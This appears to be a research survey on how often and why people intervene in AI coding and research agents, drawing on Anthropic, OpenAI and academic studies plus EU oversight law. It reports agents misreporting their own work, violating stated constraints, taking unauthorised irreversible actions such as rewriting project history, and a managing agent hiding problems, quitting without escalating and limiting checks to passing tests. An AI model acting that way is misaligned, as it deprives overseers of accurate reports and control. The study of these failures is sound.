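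Two features of the data weaken the link to experience. First, the figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so an account with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use a tool that heavily probably trusted it more than most to begin with, and those who didn't like it had stopped using it. The share of users on auto-approval could therefore rise with experience even if nobody changed their habits. Second, experienced users interrupt more often per turn, but if their turns run more than about 1.8 times as long as beginners' turns, they interrupt less often per hour of agent work.

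Baumann and colleagues found interruptions in 4.5% of turns, with little change from January to September 2026. That is below even the rate for beginners in Anthropic's data, which is odd for early adopters. A milder intervention, *pushback*, was much more common. In 45.7% of turns, the user let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected the result or reported that it didn't work. Together, interruptions and pushback came to 50.2%.

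The 46% is a rough figure. A small language model labelled the pushback after reading each prompt and the conversation before it. On 100 prompts that people had also labelled, it agreed with them 79 times on whether there was pushback, while two human annotators had agreed with each other on 85 of 90. The category is also broad, since it includes users who change their requirements halfway through, which may not reflect any fault of the agent.

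The intervention rate depends heavily on whether pushback counts. SWE-chat has about 12.7 prompts per session, so interruptions alone come to roughly 0.6 per session, and interruptions plus pushback to about 6.4. These figures are approximate because they apply rates from Claude Code sessions to all the agents in the dataset. Counting only interruptions, people stepped in about a fifth as often per session as they did per request at Zafin, but with pushback included, they stepped in more often than Anthropic's staff did at the start of its study.

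Baumann and colleagues use "vibe coding" for sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept. These sessions grew from under 20% of all sessions in February to over 50% in recent months. Interruptions and pushback per turn barely changed over that period, and pushback was about as common in vibe-coding sessions as in others.

The sample is skewed, as the researchers acknowledge. It covers 589 people who chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the project of the company that makes the logging tool. The data include only sessions in which some of the work reached the project's saved history. Sessions in which a developer gave up and discarded everything are therefore missing, and pushback may well be higher in those. The mix of agents is also changing. Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% in the April version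 to 69% in September, as developers added other agents.

The two studies disagree on whether Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic reports that it does, and that the gap widens on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues find the opposite, with the agent asking in about 3% of turns and users interrupting in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. They seem to have counted only questions that Claude Code asked through a special tool. This would leave out questions it wrote at the end of a message, which may explain at least part of the difference.

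### How much work involves a person at all

Anthropic's customers also build their own agents on its models. Anthropic can see these agents' individual tool calls but can't link them into sessions. It took a random sample of 998,481 calls and had Claude judge, from the instructions and conversation up to that point, whether a person was involved. Claude judged that 73% of the calls had some human involvement. The share was 87% for the simplest goals, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

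These figures are upper limits on human involvement. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes saw a person where there was none. Text written by a human can appear in a log with nobody steering, for instance when an agent is moderating users' posts. So as far as the logs show, at least 13% of calls on the simplest tasks and at least 33% on complex ones ran with nobody involved. A customer may still have had someone check the result later, which Anthropic could not see. The size of the gap between simple and complex work is less certain, because Claude may have mistakenly seen a person more often on one kind than on the other.

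Anthropic offers two explanations for the gap. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. The sample gives an agent that makes 500 calls as much weight as 500 agents that make one call each, so none of the percentages is a share of agents or tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures whole tasks, but only within the company's research organisation, which includes infrastructure builders and project managers as well as researchers. It reports that in the preceding six months, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person 4 to 8 hours involved at least one intervention. It also reports that more complex tasks need more steering.

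OpenAI used an AI agent to do the labelling. Task length is an estimate of how long a person would have needed. OpenAI measured success only on tasks whose outcome it could establish. It doesn't report how accurate the agent's labels are or define "intervention".

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could make the published figure too high or too low. Researchers who step in often remark on whether the work is good, which makes the outcome easier to establish, so tasks that ran without comment may be more likely to end up as uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had 100 tasks of this length and could establish the outcome of 60. Forty of those succeeded, 22 with an intervention, which gives 55%. If 20 of the 40 uncertain tasks also succeeded, only five of them with an intervention, the share among all successes would be 27 out of 60, or 45%. But tasks with a clear test of success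 may need less help than others, in which case the published figure would be too low.

The figure also counts only successful tasks, so it excludes those that failed despite several interventions, and it doesn't show how many of the successful ones would have succeeded without help. Still, it qualifies the milestone that OpenAI announced in the same post, an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes human direction, and the figure suggests that this direction often continues after the work has started.

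Technical support from colleagues did decline at OpenAI. Researchers posted less often in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that made up the difference. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. Questions that used to go to colleagues probably now go to agents. That saves human time, but none of these measures of intervention in agents' runs would record it.

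### Chat conversations

The study of 249,834 Claude.ai conversations, in which people led 72% of the time, covers chats rather than agents. It is still a useful comparison because Shao and colleagues also looked at where the conversations went wrong. They found *friction*, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of them. The user actively tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of those cases, or about 39% of all conversations. The user caused the friction in 19.4% of cases, mostly through vague requests, and in 42.0% the user and the model compounded each other's mistakes.

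People also put in more effort when more was at stake. Conversations about trivial, easily reversed matters averaged 6.5 turns, while those with severe legal, financial or public consequences averaged 12.4. Users took the answer unchanged in 21% of the trivial conversations and 13% of the severe ones. In the tool calls of Anthropic's customers, by contrast, human involvement fell as goals became more complex. Both findings can hold because high stakes and complexity are different things. They may also reflect the products, since a chat waits for the user after every answer and an agent doesn't have to.

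In an earlier report, the successor to its September 2025 study of Claude usage, Anthropic classed just over half of Claude.ai conversations as *augmentation*, in which the user learns, works on a task step by step or gets feedback. Shao and colleagues put 72% at the level where the person leads. Some of the difference may come from the months between the samples, but the categories also differ. A person can lead a conversation that consists of a single order, which Anthropic may well have classed as automation.

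### Which figures can be compared

| Source | People and period | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Own staff, August to December 2025 | Interventions per session | 5.4, falling to 3.3 |
| Daya and colleagues | Zafin developers, 49 feature requests | Interventions per request | Mean 2.9, median 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Code users who joined after 19 September 2025 | Turns the user interrupted | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
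| Baumann and colleagues | Open-source developers, January to September 2026 | Turns the user interrupted | 4.5% |
| Baumann and colleagues | Same | Turns with an interruption or pushback | 50.2% |
| Anthropic | Customers' own agents, 998,481 tool calls | Tool calls with a person involved | 87% on the simplest tasks, 67% on complex ones |
| OpenAI | Own research organisation, six months of 2026 | Successful 4 to 8 hour tasks with an intervention | Over half |
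| Shao and colleagues | Claude.ai users, 25 April to 9 May 2026 | Chats with friction | 49.7% |

The figures that are easiest to compare across sources are Anthropic's and Baumann et al.'s on turn length and interruptions in Claude Code, because they cover the same product and use nearly the same unit. They come from different users and months, though, so a gap of a few percentage points is weak evidence about the agent. Comparisons within one source are safer, such as those between the two Zafin codebases, between simple and complex tool calls, and between earlier and later data on Anthropic's staff, although the staff's tasks may have changed in between.

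Three of the results are close to 50%, but this is a coincidence because they measure different things. OpenAI's figure is the share of successful tasks that involved an intervention, and each task would take a person several hours. The SWE-chat figure is the share of single turns that users pushed back on, and most turns last under a minute. Shao and colleagues counted whole chats with a problem, including some in which the user did nothing about it. If users pushed back on half of an agent's turns, almost every long task would include an intervention, so OpenAI's figure would be close to 100% if its researchers behaved like the developers in SWE-chat.

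Zafin's agents had 2.9 interventions per feature request, and Claude Code had 3.3 per session. One feature request may take many sessions, so these figures don't show that Zafin's agents needed less help.

Only two of these sources track how often people intervene over time, and their results differ. Anthropic's staff intervened less per session in the last months of 2025, while the developers in SWE-chat corrected their agents about as often per turn in September 2026 as in January. Both could be true of the same people if agents get further with each prompt, so that a session needs fewer prompts.

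## Why agents stop and why people step in

Either the agent or the person can end a stretch of work, and their reasons differ. Anthropic's February 2026 study lists the most common reasons for each in Claude Code, based on a sample of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The two halves of the table are separate lists.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
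|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get missing credentials, tokens or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying | 7% |
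| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

### When the agent stops

The agent's reasons for stopping add up to 92%. They probably cover only turns that ended with a request to the user, because the list leaves out finishing the work, which must be a very common reason for a turn to end.

The largest group, at 35%, is hard to interpret. Suppose a developer asks for a search box, and the agent offers either the database's built-in search or a separate service that handles misspellings. The developer may care which she gets. If she has no preference and just picks the first, the agent could have chosen for her. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect its behaviour. In Plan Mode, Claude Code presents a plan for the user to accept before it changes anything,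 so some of the 35% may come from a setting the user switched on.

The 11% for approval seems to cover only the cases where Claude itself stopped to request it. If Anthropic had also counted Claude Code's default permission prompts, approvals would probably outnumber everything else on the list.

An agent can also ask about the wrong thing. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, with AI models playing users who leave some of their requirements unsaid. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about one the user had already stated and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Some of the questions about stated requirements may be confirmations that the user wanted. When simulated users asked to review an action before the agent took it, agents asked a question in 78% of runs, mostly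 to confirm.

Most of the omissions were in tasks that involved finding information, and on those tasks only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked for clarification in more than 5% of runs. About 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task, and runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four runs failed. A real user might have known the right year, but might also have guessed.

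### When the person interrupts

Anthropic's listed reasons for human interruptions account for 68% of them, and Anthropic notes that the list is not exhaustive. Listed reasons that involve no obvious mistake by the agent account for 19% of interruptions. In these cases, the user had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed the requirements.

The largest category, at 32%, combines correcting the agent's mistakes with supplying facts it lacks, which would need different remedies. In the clinic example, the developer did both by mentioning the existing scheduling program. The mistake matters more if the agent could have found that program by searching the code, and the missing fact matters more if it couldn't.

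Claude produced these categories by reading each pause or interruption with the surrounding session and grouping similar reasons. Anthropic's researchers then merged some groups and edited their names. For privacy reasons, they can't inspect the underlying sessions by hand, but they check such labels against internal data where possible. Claude was also judging why people interrupted a Claude model, so it may have been inclined to describe an error as missing context.

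### Corrections in 20,574 coding sessions

Outside researchers have examined corrections in much more detail, using sessions that developers made public. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined 14,789 sessions exported with the SpecStory tool and 5,785 from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so their data partly overlap with those of Baumann and colleagues. They looked for *misalignment*, which they define as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back.

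They used GPT-5.4 at every stage. It first read each session as a whole and extracted candidate episodes, with quotations as evidence. A second pass reduced the 29,896 candidates to 16,118. In most of the rejected candidates, the model had either criticised the agent for behaviour that the developer never complained about or blamed it on the basis of actions or files that the log didn't show. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be real. On a small sample of sessions, they also found that the method had captured most of the episodes a person would have found.

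GPT-5.4 then labelled the form each episode took. An episode could have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Form of the misalignment | Share of episodes | Example from the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.3% | Turned a small database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Built endless scrolling when asked for pagination |
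| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Declared a feature complete just before it crashed |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Blamed an outdated cache for errors in the code |
| Did more than asked | 10.2% | Changed the slides' shape when asked why one was in landscape |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | Used syntax from a different command-line program |

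The cause labels are less informative. The most common, at 36.5%, was "instruction-following failure", which Tang and colleagues use when the agent clearly received an instruction and didn't follow it. They gave this label to 74% of the episodes in which the agent violated a constraint, where it nearly just restates the violation. In another 26.9% of episodes, the log didn't reveal a cause, so roughly six episodes in ten have no real explanation. Underspecified instructions accounted for 15.4%, acting before gathering enough information for 11.1%, and expanding the scope of the task for 9.5%. Forgetting earlier context (4.3%) and letting default habits override a stated preference (2.4%) were rarer. The cause labels matched the human experts' verdict in 72 of 100 test cases, but the experts had agreed with each other on only 65.

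Failures also varied with the type of tool. Agents that run in a terminal violated constraints in 49% of their episodes, compared with 32% for agents built into a code editor. Faulty code was more common in the editor, at 23% compared with 8% in the terminal. Tang and colleagues caution that people also used different agents for different tasks in the two groups, so the type of tool may not be the reason.

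Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while constraint violations made up a growing share of the remaining episodes in both types of tool. Misreporting's share also grew overall, but the rise wasn't statistically significant within either type of tool, so it may partly reflect the increasing number of terminal sessions, where misreporting is more common. One explanation Tang and colleagues offer is that training rewards code that passes tests, and that it is harder to measure whether an agent respected a constraint or reported its work honestly.

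Only 1,504 of the 16,118 episodes (9.3%) had a resolution that was visible in the conversation. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The developer took over in 5.5% (about 83 episodes), and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. The takeovers include cases where the developer undid the agent's work. Tang and colleagues regard the takeover figure as an underestimate because it leaves out developers who fixed the code without mentioning it in the conversation.

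The paper also concludes from the 91.5% that developers are having to deal with misalignment as it happens. That may well be true, but the figure is weak evidence for it, because the data only include episodes in which the developer objected. The data would leave out any mistake an agent noticed before anyone complained. *Atria Dawn*, which asked about difficulties whether or not anyone had objected, found that agents recovered on their own much more often.

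### What developers say about stepping in

Logs show why someone acted only if that person typed the reason. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked developers for their reasons in a survey run in August and September 2026. They recruited through social media, referrals and the survey platform Prolific, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, failed attention checks and implausibly fast answers, among others. The respondents had used coding agents for a median of 12 months, and half used them daily. Almost two-thirds lived in the United States.

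The three most common reasons developers gave for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they requested (51%). Fewer developers said they intervened because the agent was about to modify files it shouldn't touch (35%) or run a risky or destructive command (34%). These percentages are shares of developers, so they don't show how often each reason led to an intervention.

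Of the developers surveyed, 65% wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions are ambiguous. Preferences for check-ins tended to match the problems people reported. Among developers who had intervened over misunderstood tasks, 66% wanted the agent to ask about ambiguous instructions, compared with 40% of the others. Among those who had intervened because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted a check-in when use exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of the others. Preferences about risky commands showed no such link. The most popular check-in is meant to prevent harm, while developers most often step in to get the result they want. This may be because permission prompts already catch many dangerous actions, and developers may not think of refusing a prompt as intervening.

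Developers don't necessarily pay attention when an agent checks in. About 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action, such as running privileged commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. Careful code reviewers were not clearly less likely to do this (61%, compared with 67% of everyone else).

The survey also asked developers when they choose to work without an agent, and 38% said they do so when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves. Intervention logs never include this work, so studies of agent sessions underrepresent the tasks that would need the most help.

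### What the person supplied

In the clinic example, people stepped in to supply information, skill or permission, and the findings above can be sorted in the same way. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a proposal for when agents should stop, makes a similar distinction. If an agent is missing a detail, it should ask for that detail by name, and if it lacks authority, it should state what it is about to do and request approval.

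The table sorts the main findings into five groups and adds a sixth, reminders, which seems necessary given the evidence. The percentages measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| What the person supplied | When the agent asked | When the person stepped in |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Vague requests: 13% of Claude Code's stops | Underspecified instructions: 15% of misalignment episodes |
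| Preference | Choice of approach: 35% of stops | Changed requirements: 5% of interruptions |
| Skill | Not listed | Wrong or overcomplicated approach: 54% of surveyed developers; faulty code: 18% of episodes |
| Permission | Approval: 11% of stops | Off-limits files: 35% of developers; risky commands: 34% |
| Physical or account access | Credentials: 12% of stops | Captchas and pages that fail to load |
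| A reminder of something already said | Stated requirements: 53% of questions in *PersonaCUABench* | Instruction-following failures: 36% of episodes |

*Information and preference* recur most consistently, and they are hard to tell apart because people often discover a preference only when the agent goes against it. In Guo and colleagues' browser study, participants who asked the agent to buy toothpaste didn't think to name a brand until they saw it choosing one. Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, found something similar in journals that 145 first-year software engineering students kept of their work with generative AI tools. Of the 172 interventions the students reported, 74.4% were made because the output didn't suit the task, for instance because it was too generic or too complex, and only 16.9% because it was wrong. These proportions may not carry over, because the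 students worked mostly on requirements and designs, not code, and were using AI to generate material instead of supervising agents. But the pattern fits the survey, in which developers intervened mainly over direction and scope.

Lack of *skill* is another recurring reason for human involvement, but agents rarely stop because of it. An agent that has misdiagnosed a bug usually doesn't know it, whereas it can recognise that it lacks a password and ask for one. *Wink*, which reviewed hundreds of coding runs that users had marked as disliked, found reasoning problems and failed tool calls among the main types of misbehaviour.

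*Access* is prominent in two of the studies. In the browser study, people took over to solve captchas, which websites use to block automated visitors, and to work menus that the agent couldn't operate. For Claude Code, 12% of stops were requests for credentials, and some of the 21% that sought diagnostic information may also belong here. For example, an agent might ask what an app looks like on the user's phone because it has no access to the phone.

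*Permission* makes up a small share of the agent's stops, but the worst failures in the session data involved it. Tang and colleagues found only 11 episodes that caused hard-to-reverse damage. In most of them, the agent did something the developer had not authorised, such as finalising a release without confirmation or rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work.

*Reminders* are interventions in which the person gives the agent no new information. In the browser study, agents ignored limits that the user had stated at the start, such as shoes "under $100". *Wink* lists failures to follow explicit instructions as a type of misbehaviour, and the coding sessions had instruction-following failures too. Together, these findings suggest that people spend a good part of their effort repeating instructions. Reminders look like the easiest interventions to remove, although the growing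 share of constraint violations suggests that better models haven't yet eliminated the need for them.

One form of help fits none of the six groups. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent to speed up programs that run on graphics processors, and sent it 162 messages over about 11,500 tool calls. They report that every large gain followed a question that moved the agent to a different part of the system or rejected a limit it had claimed, and none followed a message that supplied information. Thirteen of the messages asked the agent to check a measurement, such as whether an apparent improvement was just noise. The researchers describe the person's contribution as doubt. This is one project, and the researchers were judging the value of their own messages. They also define information narrowly, since a well-chosen question itself tells the agent where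 to look.

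## Telling reducible interventions from necessary ones

The type of help a person gave is often a poor guide to whether the intervention could be removed. Reminders look reducible and permissions look necessary, but a person may give a permission that no rule required, or answer a question that a note in the project files would have settled. Three tests are more reliable, although each can mislead on its own. They check whether the need returns after the lesson has been built into the system, whether the result would have been worse without the person, and whether a law, a contract or an owner reserves the decision for a person.

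### Does the need return?

In the clinic example, the developer can add her answer about time zones to the instructions the agent reads at the start of every run. If the agent doesn't ask about time zones in later runs, the intervention was one-off. If it keeps stopping for the same reason, the intervention is recurring, and she is probably supplying something that is hard to write down.

A repeated intervention is a good candidate for removal if nobody has changed the system yet, but it is more likely to be necessary if it continues after a well-made change. In one of Herrmann's examples of a routine intervention that calls for a permanent change, a brake assistant makes a truck brake needlessly when cars join the motorway just ahead of it. If drivers override it at every entrance, the system could suppress the brake there and sound a warning in the cabin.

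If a need for intervention doesn't return in the next few runs, that is weak evidence that a new rule removed it. A need that arises in one run in five has about a one-in-three chance of not appearing in the next five runs, even if nobody wrote anything down. The need can also disappear because the new rule gives a wrong answer and nobody notices. If the developer's note tells the agent to use the main clinic's time zone, the agent will stop asking, and patients in the other zone may get their reminders at the wrong hour.

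### Would the result have been worse?

One way to test whether an intervention was necessary is to *replay* the run. The tester restores the files and the conversation to the point just before the person spoke, lets the agent continue alone and compares the finished work. Agents rarely do the same thing twice, so the comparison needs several replays with the person's input and several without it, which gets expensive on long tasks. Reboot, the system that translates C programs into Rust, saves a backup after each agent step, so a tester could return to an earlier point. But a full translation took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780, and Wang and colleagues considered repeated runs impractical. Replay also fails once the agent has done something in the outside world that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

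An easier method is to have the agent record what it would have done while the person decides without seeing that record. The person's decision stands. Suppose the two agree on 95 of 100 approvals. Someone then has to work out who was right about the other five. If the person was right in four cases and the agent in one, the person improved a net three decisions in a hundred.

This comparison misses any mistake that the person and the agent both made. It also can't show what the agent's choice would have led to, because only the person's choice took effect. Rare disagreements are also easy to miss. Even if the two agree in all 100 of 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could be nearly 3%, which is a lot if the disagreements are about deleting patients' records.

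Records of past cases can sometimes replace both methods. In another of Herrmann's examples, a plant operator gets a warning that a pump is about to fail. She keeps a spare ready and ignores the warning to see whether it was right. She can also check whether a higher alarm threshold would have suppressed earlier warnings that proved correct. Past cases help only if someone recorded how they turned out, and deliberately ignoring a warning is sensible only when a wrong guess would do little harm.

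### Does someone reserve the decision?

This test can be done by reading the rules, without an experiment. In the clinic example, the approval of the database change is necessary if the database's owner requires it. But the test doesn't show whether the approval does any good, and someone who approves everything within a second may satisfy the rule as well as someone who reads carefully.

Owners can also decide in advance. If the database's owner permits any change that only adds a column, that one decision replaces a long series of approvals. People also easily mistake a habit for a rule. For example, when a coding tool asks permission by default, the person who could change that setting may never have considered it.

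### Sixteen interventions in a materials project

Fei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MatHarness*, apply a version of the recurrence test to a system of agents that does computational materials research, from choosing a question to writing the paper. In its one full trial, the system studied alloys of copper and zinc, which industry uses as catalysts for making methanol. It investigated whether zinc atoms gather at the surface when other molecules stick to it. The project lasted several weeks and used 13,679 tool calls and about 970 hours of graphics-processor time. People intervened 16 times, and the paper splits that total in two:

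*H = H_cap + H_run*

*H_cap* counts one-time interventions that build up the system's abilities, and *H_run* counts those that recur in every project. In this project, *H_cap* was 4 and *H_run* was 12. If that split holds, the average over *N* projects is *H_run + H_cap ÷ N*, or 12.4 interventions per project over ten projects. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on whether the 12 interventions do recur.

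Three of the four one-off interventions were technical corrections, and the fourth was a constraint on method. They covered which processors suit which size of simulation, which processes the system may stop on shared machines, how to restart from a damaged checkpoint, and when to reject a result as physically suspect. The developers turned each into a reusable skill the first time it came up, and Fei and colleagues report that none recurred.

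The project included 191 simulation runs, so some of these problems had chances to return. But there has been no second project, so the claim that the skills will carry over is still a prediction. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the checkpoint fix, listing it as a human correction but describing MatHarness as tracing the fault itself. If the agent did find the cause, it may not have needed human help even the first time.

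A lesson can stop questions from being asked without answering them, as with the rule for suspect results. The rule rejects any energy shift larger than 0.5 electronvolts because the simulated surface has probably rearranged itself. It removed eight results, but the paper uses a shift of −0.65 electronvolts from a later series as evidence. If the rule was meant to apply to that series too, someone made an exception, and human judgement may still be needed.

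### Are the other twelve irreducible?

Fei and colleagues call the twelve "per-run irreducible interventions". One is the initial research question, which is part of writing the task. Two changed the project's goal, and nine were approvals. The right-hand column below is an untested judgement based on the paper's descriptions.

| What the person approved | Could a written rule replace it next time? |
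|---|---|
| The research proposal and experiment plan | No, it depends on what the laboratory wants to study |
| One standard for how finely every simulation samples the material | Yes, it became a standing check |
| Spending the simulation budget on a ranked queue | Yes, if the owner sets a budget in advance |
| Testing a fast approximate model against full simulations | Probably |
| Using the fast model only to order the queue | Probably |
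| Keeping simulations that levelled off without fully converging | Probably, given a standard for quality |
| Extending the study to zinc-rich alloys | Only within a budget and scope set in advance |
| Moving computing time to a new series of simulations | Only within a budget set in advance |
| The final list of claims | No, the scientists answer for what they publish |

The approval of the sampling standard is the clearest labelling mistake. An auditing agent had blocked a comparison between simulations of different crystal faces because they used different sampling. The person then agreed to make uniform sampling a permanent requirement, which a program now checks automatically. The four one-off corrections followed the same pattern. Moving this approval into *H_cap* changes the split to 5 and 11. Moving the three marked "probably" as well makes it 8 and 8, and the ten-project average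 falls from 12.4 to 8.8.

The approvals also seem to have changed little. Fei and colleagues report no refusals, but with only nine approvals this is weak evidence, because a person who refuses one proposal in ten would still approve nine in a row about 39% of the time. Several of the decisions confirmed what the agents had proposed. The ranking of the crystal faces stayed the same after uniform sampling was introduced.

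The approval that most plausibly mattered moved computing time to a new series of simulations. The draft paper's main claim was that the molecule formate draws zinc to the surface on one crystal face and drives it away on another. The auditing agent pointed out that the two simulations also differed in how densely formate covered the surface. The new series showed that sparse formate draws zinc to the surface on both faces, so the draft claim was wrong. Without the series, the error would probably have stayed in the paper. But an agent found the flaw and requested the new simulations, and approving the request without reading it would have had the same effect.

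Choosing among research proposals is different, because the person picked one from several. The two changes of goal also look like real contributions, but the evidence is mixed. One widened the main question to include the shape of the surface, and the paper credits this change to the person in one place and to MatHarness in another. The other split the work into two papers, which were later merged. The only visible trace of the split is a stray reference to a "companion study" in the final manuscript, and the result would hardly have been worse if the work had never been split.

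The number of approvals also depends on where the developers put the checkpoints. The research agent is told that nobody is available to answer questions and that it should use its best judgement, so approvals come from gates that the developers added at important decisions. The people who own the processors and sign the paper have good reason to keep some of these gates. Those approvals are necessary by authority, but the system might have managed without them.

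### What reached the person in Reboot

Reboot's log is more useful for checking labels, because Wang and colleagues published the text of every message the user sent. A delegate agent standing in for the user had already settled routine escalations such as badly formatted output, temporary service errors and requests to reset a retry limit. The 29 escalations that reached the user took about five minutes each, less than two and a half hours in total, while the system ran for about 291 hours.

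| Type of intervention | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying the task | 10 | Whether a drop in test coverage is acceptable |
| Clarifying the workflow | 7 | Continuing past the limit on attempts |
| Correcting a misbehaving agent | 6 | A translator wrote analysis instead of code for three rounds |
| Making a design decision | 3 | Which operating-system functions to leave out |
| Fixing a system fault | 3 | Restarting an agent that had stopped responding |

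Wang and colleagues argue that better instructions and better handling of escalations could, in principle, address every intervention except the three design decisions. More reliable software could presumably prevent the system faults. On their view, about nine in ten of the interventions are reducible.

Much of the log supports them. In 11 of the 29 messages, the user told the agents to keep working without a limit on time or attempts. Seven of those came from the translation of pocketpy, a small Python interpreter that needed 11 interventions in all. Reboot creates a new managing agent for each stage of a translation, so an answer given at one stage apparently did not reach the next. These interventions recurred only because nobody had yet added the answer to the instructions that every manager reads, which would have been easy.

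The instruction did not always work even within a stage. During the pocketpy translation, the user lifted the limit and told the manager to continue as long as there was progress. Later in the same stage, with 35 of 44 tests passing, the translating agent suggested treating the work as finished, and the user had to intervene again.

Other cases, though labeled task clarification, look harder to turn into rules than the label suggests. When the agents simplify a C program, they have to preserve its test coverage (the share of the code that the tests run). They could accept a drop of up to about 6% without asking. In mujs, the JavaScript interpreter, coverage was still 12.4% below target after one round of rework, and the user told the agents to try a few more times and then move on. In wren, another interpreter, the drop was 11.1% after five rounds, and the user rejected the result and made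 the agents recheck 125 deleted tests one by one. No single coverage threshold would produce both decisions. The user seems to have been judging whether the agents had been careful.

The label can also be wrong in the other direction. One of the three design decisions concerned a test that an agent suspected was wrong. The user told a checking agent to compare the test with the original C test and correct it only if it was wrong. The same procedure would work for any suspect test, so it could have been in the instructions from the start. The other two design decisions came from picoc and were about removing unsafe code.

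### Fewer interventions and worse results

Wang and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. Reboot normally strips a C program of its features a few at a time until it does almost nothing. It translates that minimal program, then restores the features in stages, testing each one. In the ablation, the agents translated the whole program at once. The table compares the number of interventions and the share of tests passed in a validation set the agents never saw.

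| Program | Interventions, with stages | Tests passed, with stages | Interventions, without stages | Tests passed, without stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| picoc | 4 | 69.5% | 2 | 49.0% |
| mujs with 20 old security flaws restored | 4 | 78.0% | 1 | 66.1% |
| pocketpy (two attempts without stages) | 11 | 61.6% | 0, then 2 | 14.8%, then 48.8% |
| mujs | 4 | 74.8% | 12 | 65.6% |
| awk | 1 | 78.8% | 6 | 71.9% |
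| gnu-bc | 1 | 78.6% | 6 | 67.5% |
| wren | 8 | 91.8% | 13 | 85.6% |

Results were worse without stages for every program, but the number of interventions fell for three and rose for four. In picoc, the person stepped in half as often without stages, but the translation failed about half of the validation tests, so ranking the systems by fewest interventions would have put the worse one first.

The agents working on picoc had little reason to ask for help, because their translation passed 152 of the 154 tests they could see. The gap appeared only in the validation tests, which an author had spent 10 to 20 hours per program preparing, roughly 25 to 50 times as long as it took to answer all 29 escalations. Testing whether an intervention was needed can therefore take far more human time than intervening.

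An agent that decides when to call a person also decides which cases needing a person appear in the log. In the two failed attempts at pocketpy, the manager hid such cases. In the first, the translating agent ran the original C program instead of translating it. The manager caught this but later declared the task too complex and gave up without calling the user. Wang and colleagues then removed the option of giving up. In the second attempt, the manager told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed.

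The ablation removed the stages but kept the user, so it doesn't show that the user's answers improved any translation. Each version also ran only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance. To measure what the user contributed to picoc, someone would have to replay the run from each escalation with no answer, or with an answer from the delegate.

### When the law requires a person

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit assessment, so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The person overseeing a system must be able, among other things, to disregard or reverse its output and to stop the system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, these requirements take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028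 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision. An agent that acts alone while a competent person watches and can stop it may well comply. Remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, has a stricter rule. In the 2024 text, which the German consultancy DATUREX reprints, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where that requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Where the rule applies, at least two interventions per match are necessary, even if the reviewers confirm every match.

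Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018 and concerns decisions more than system design. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

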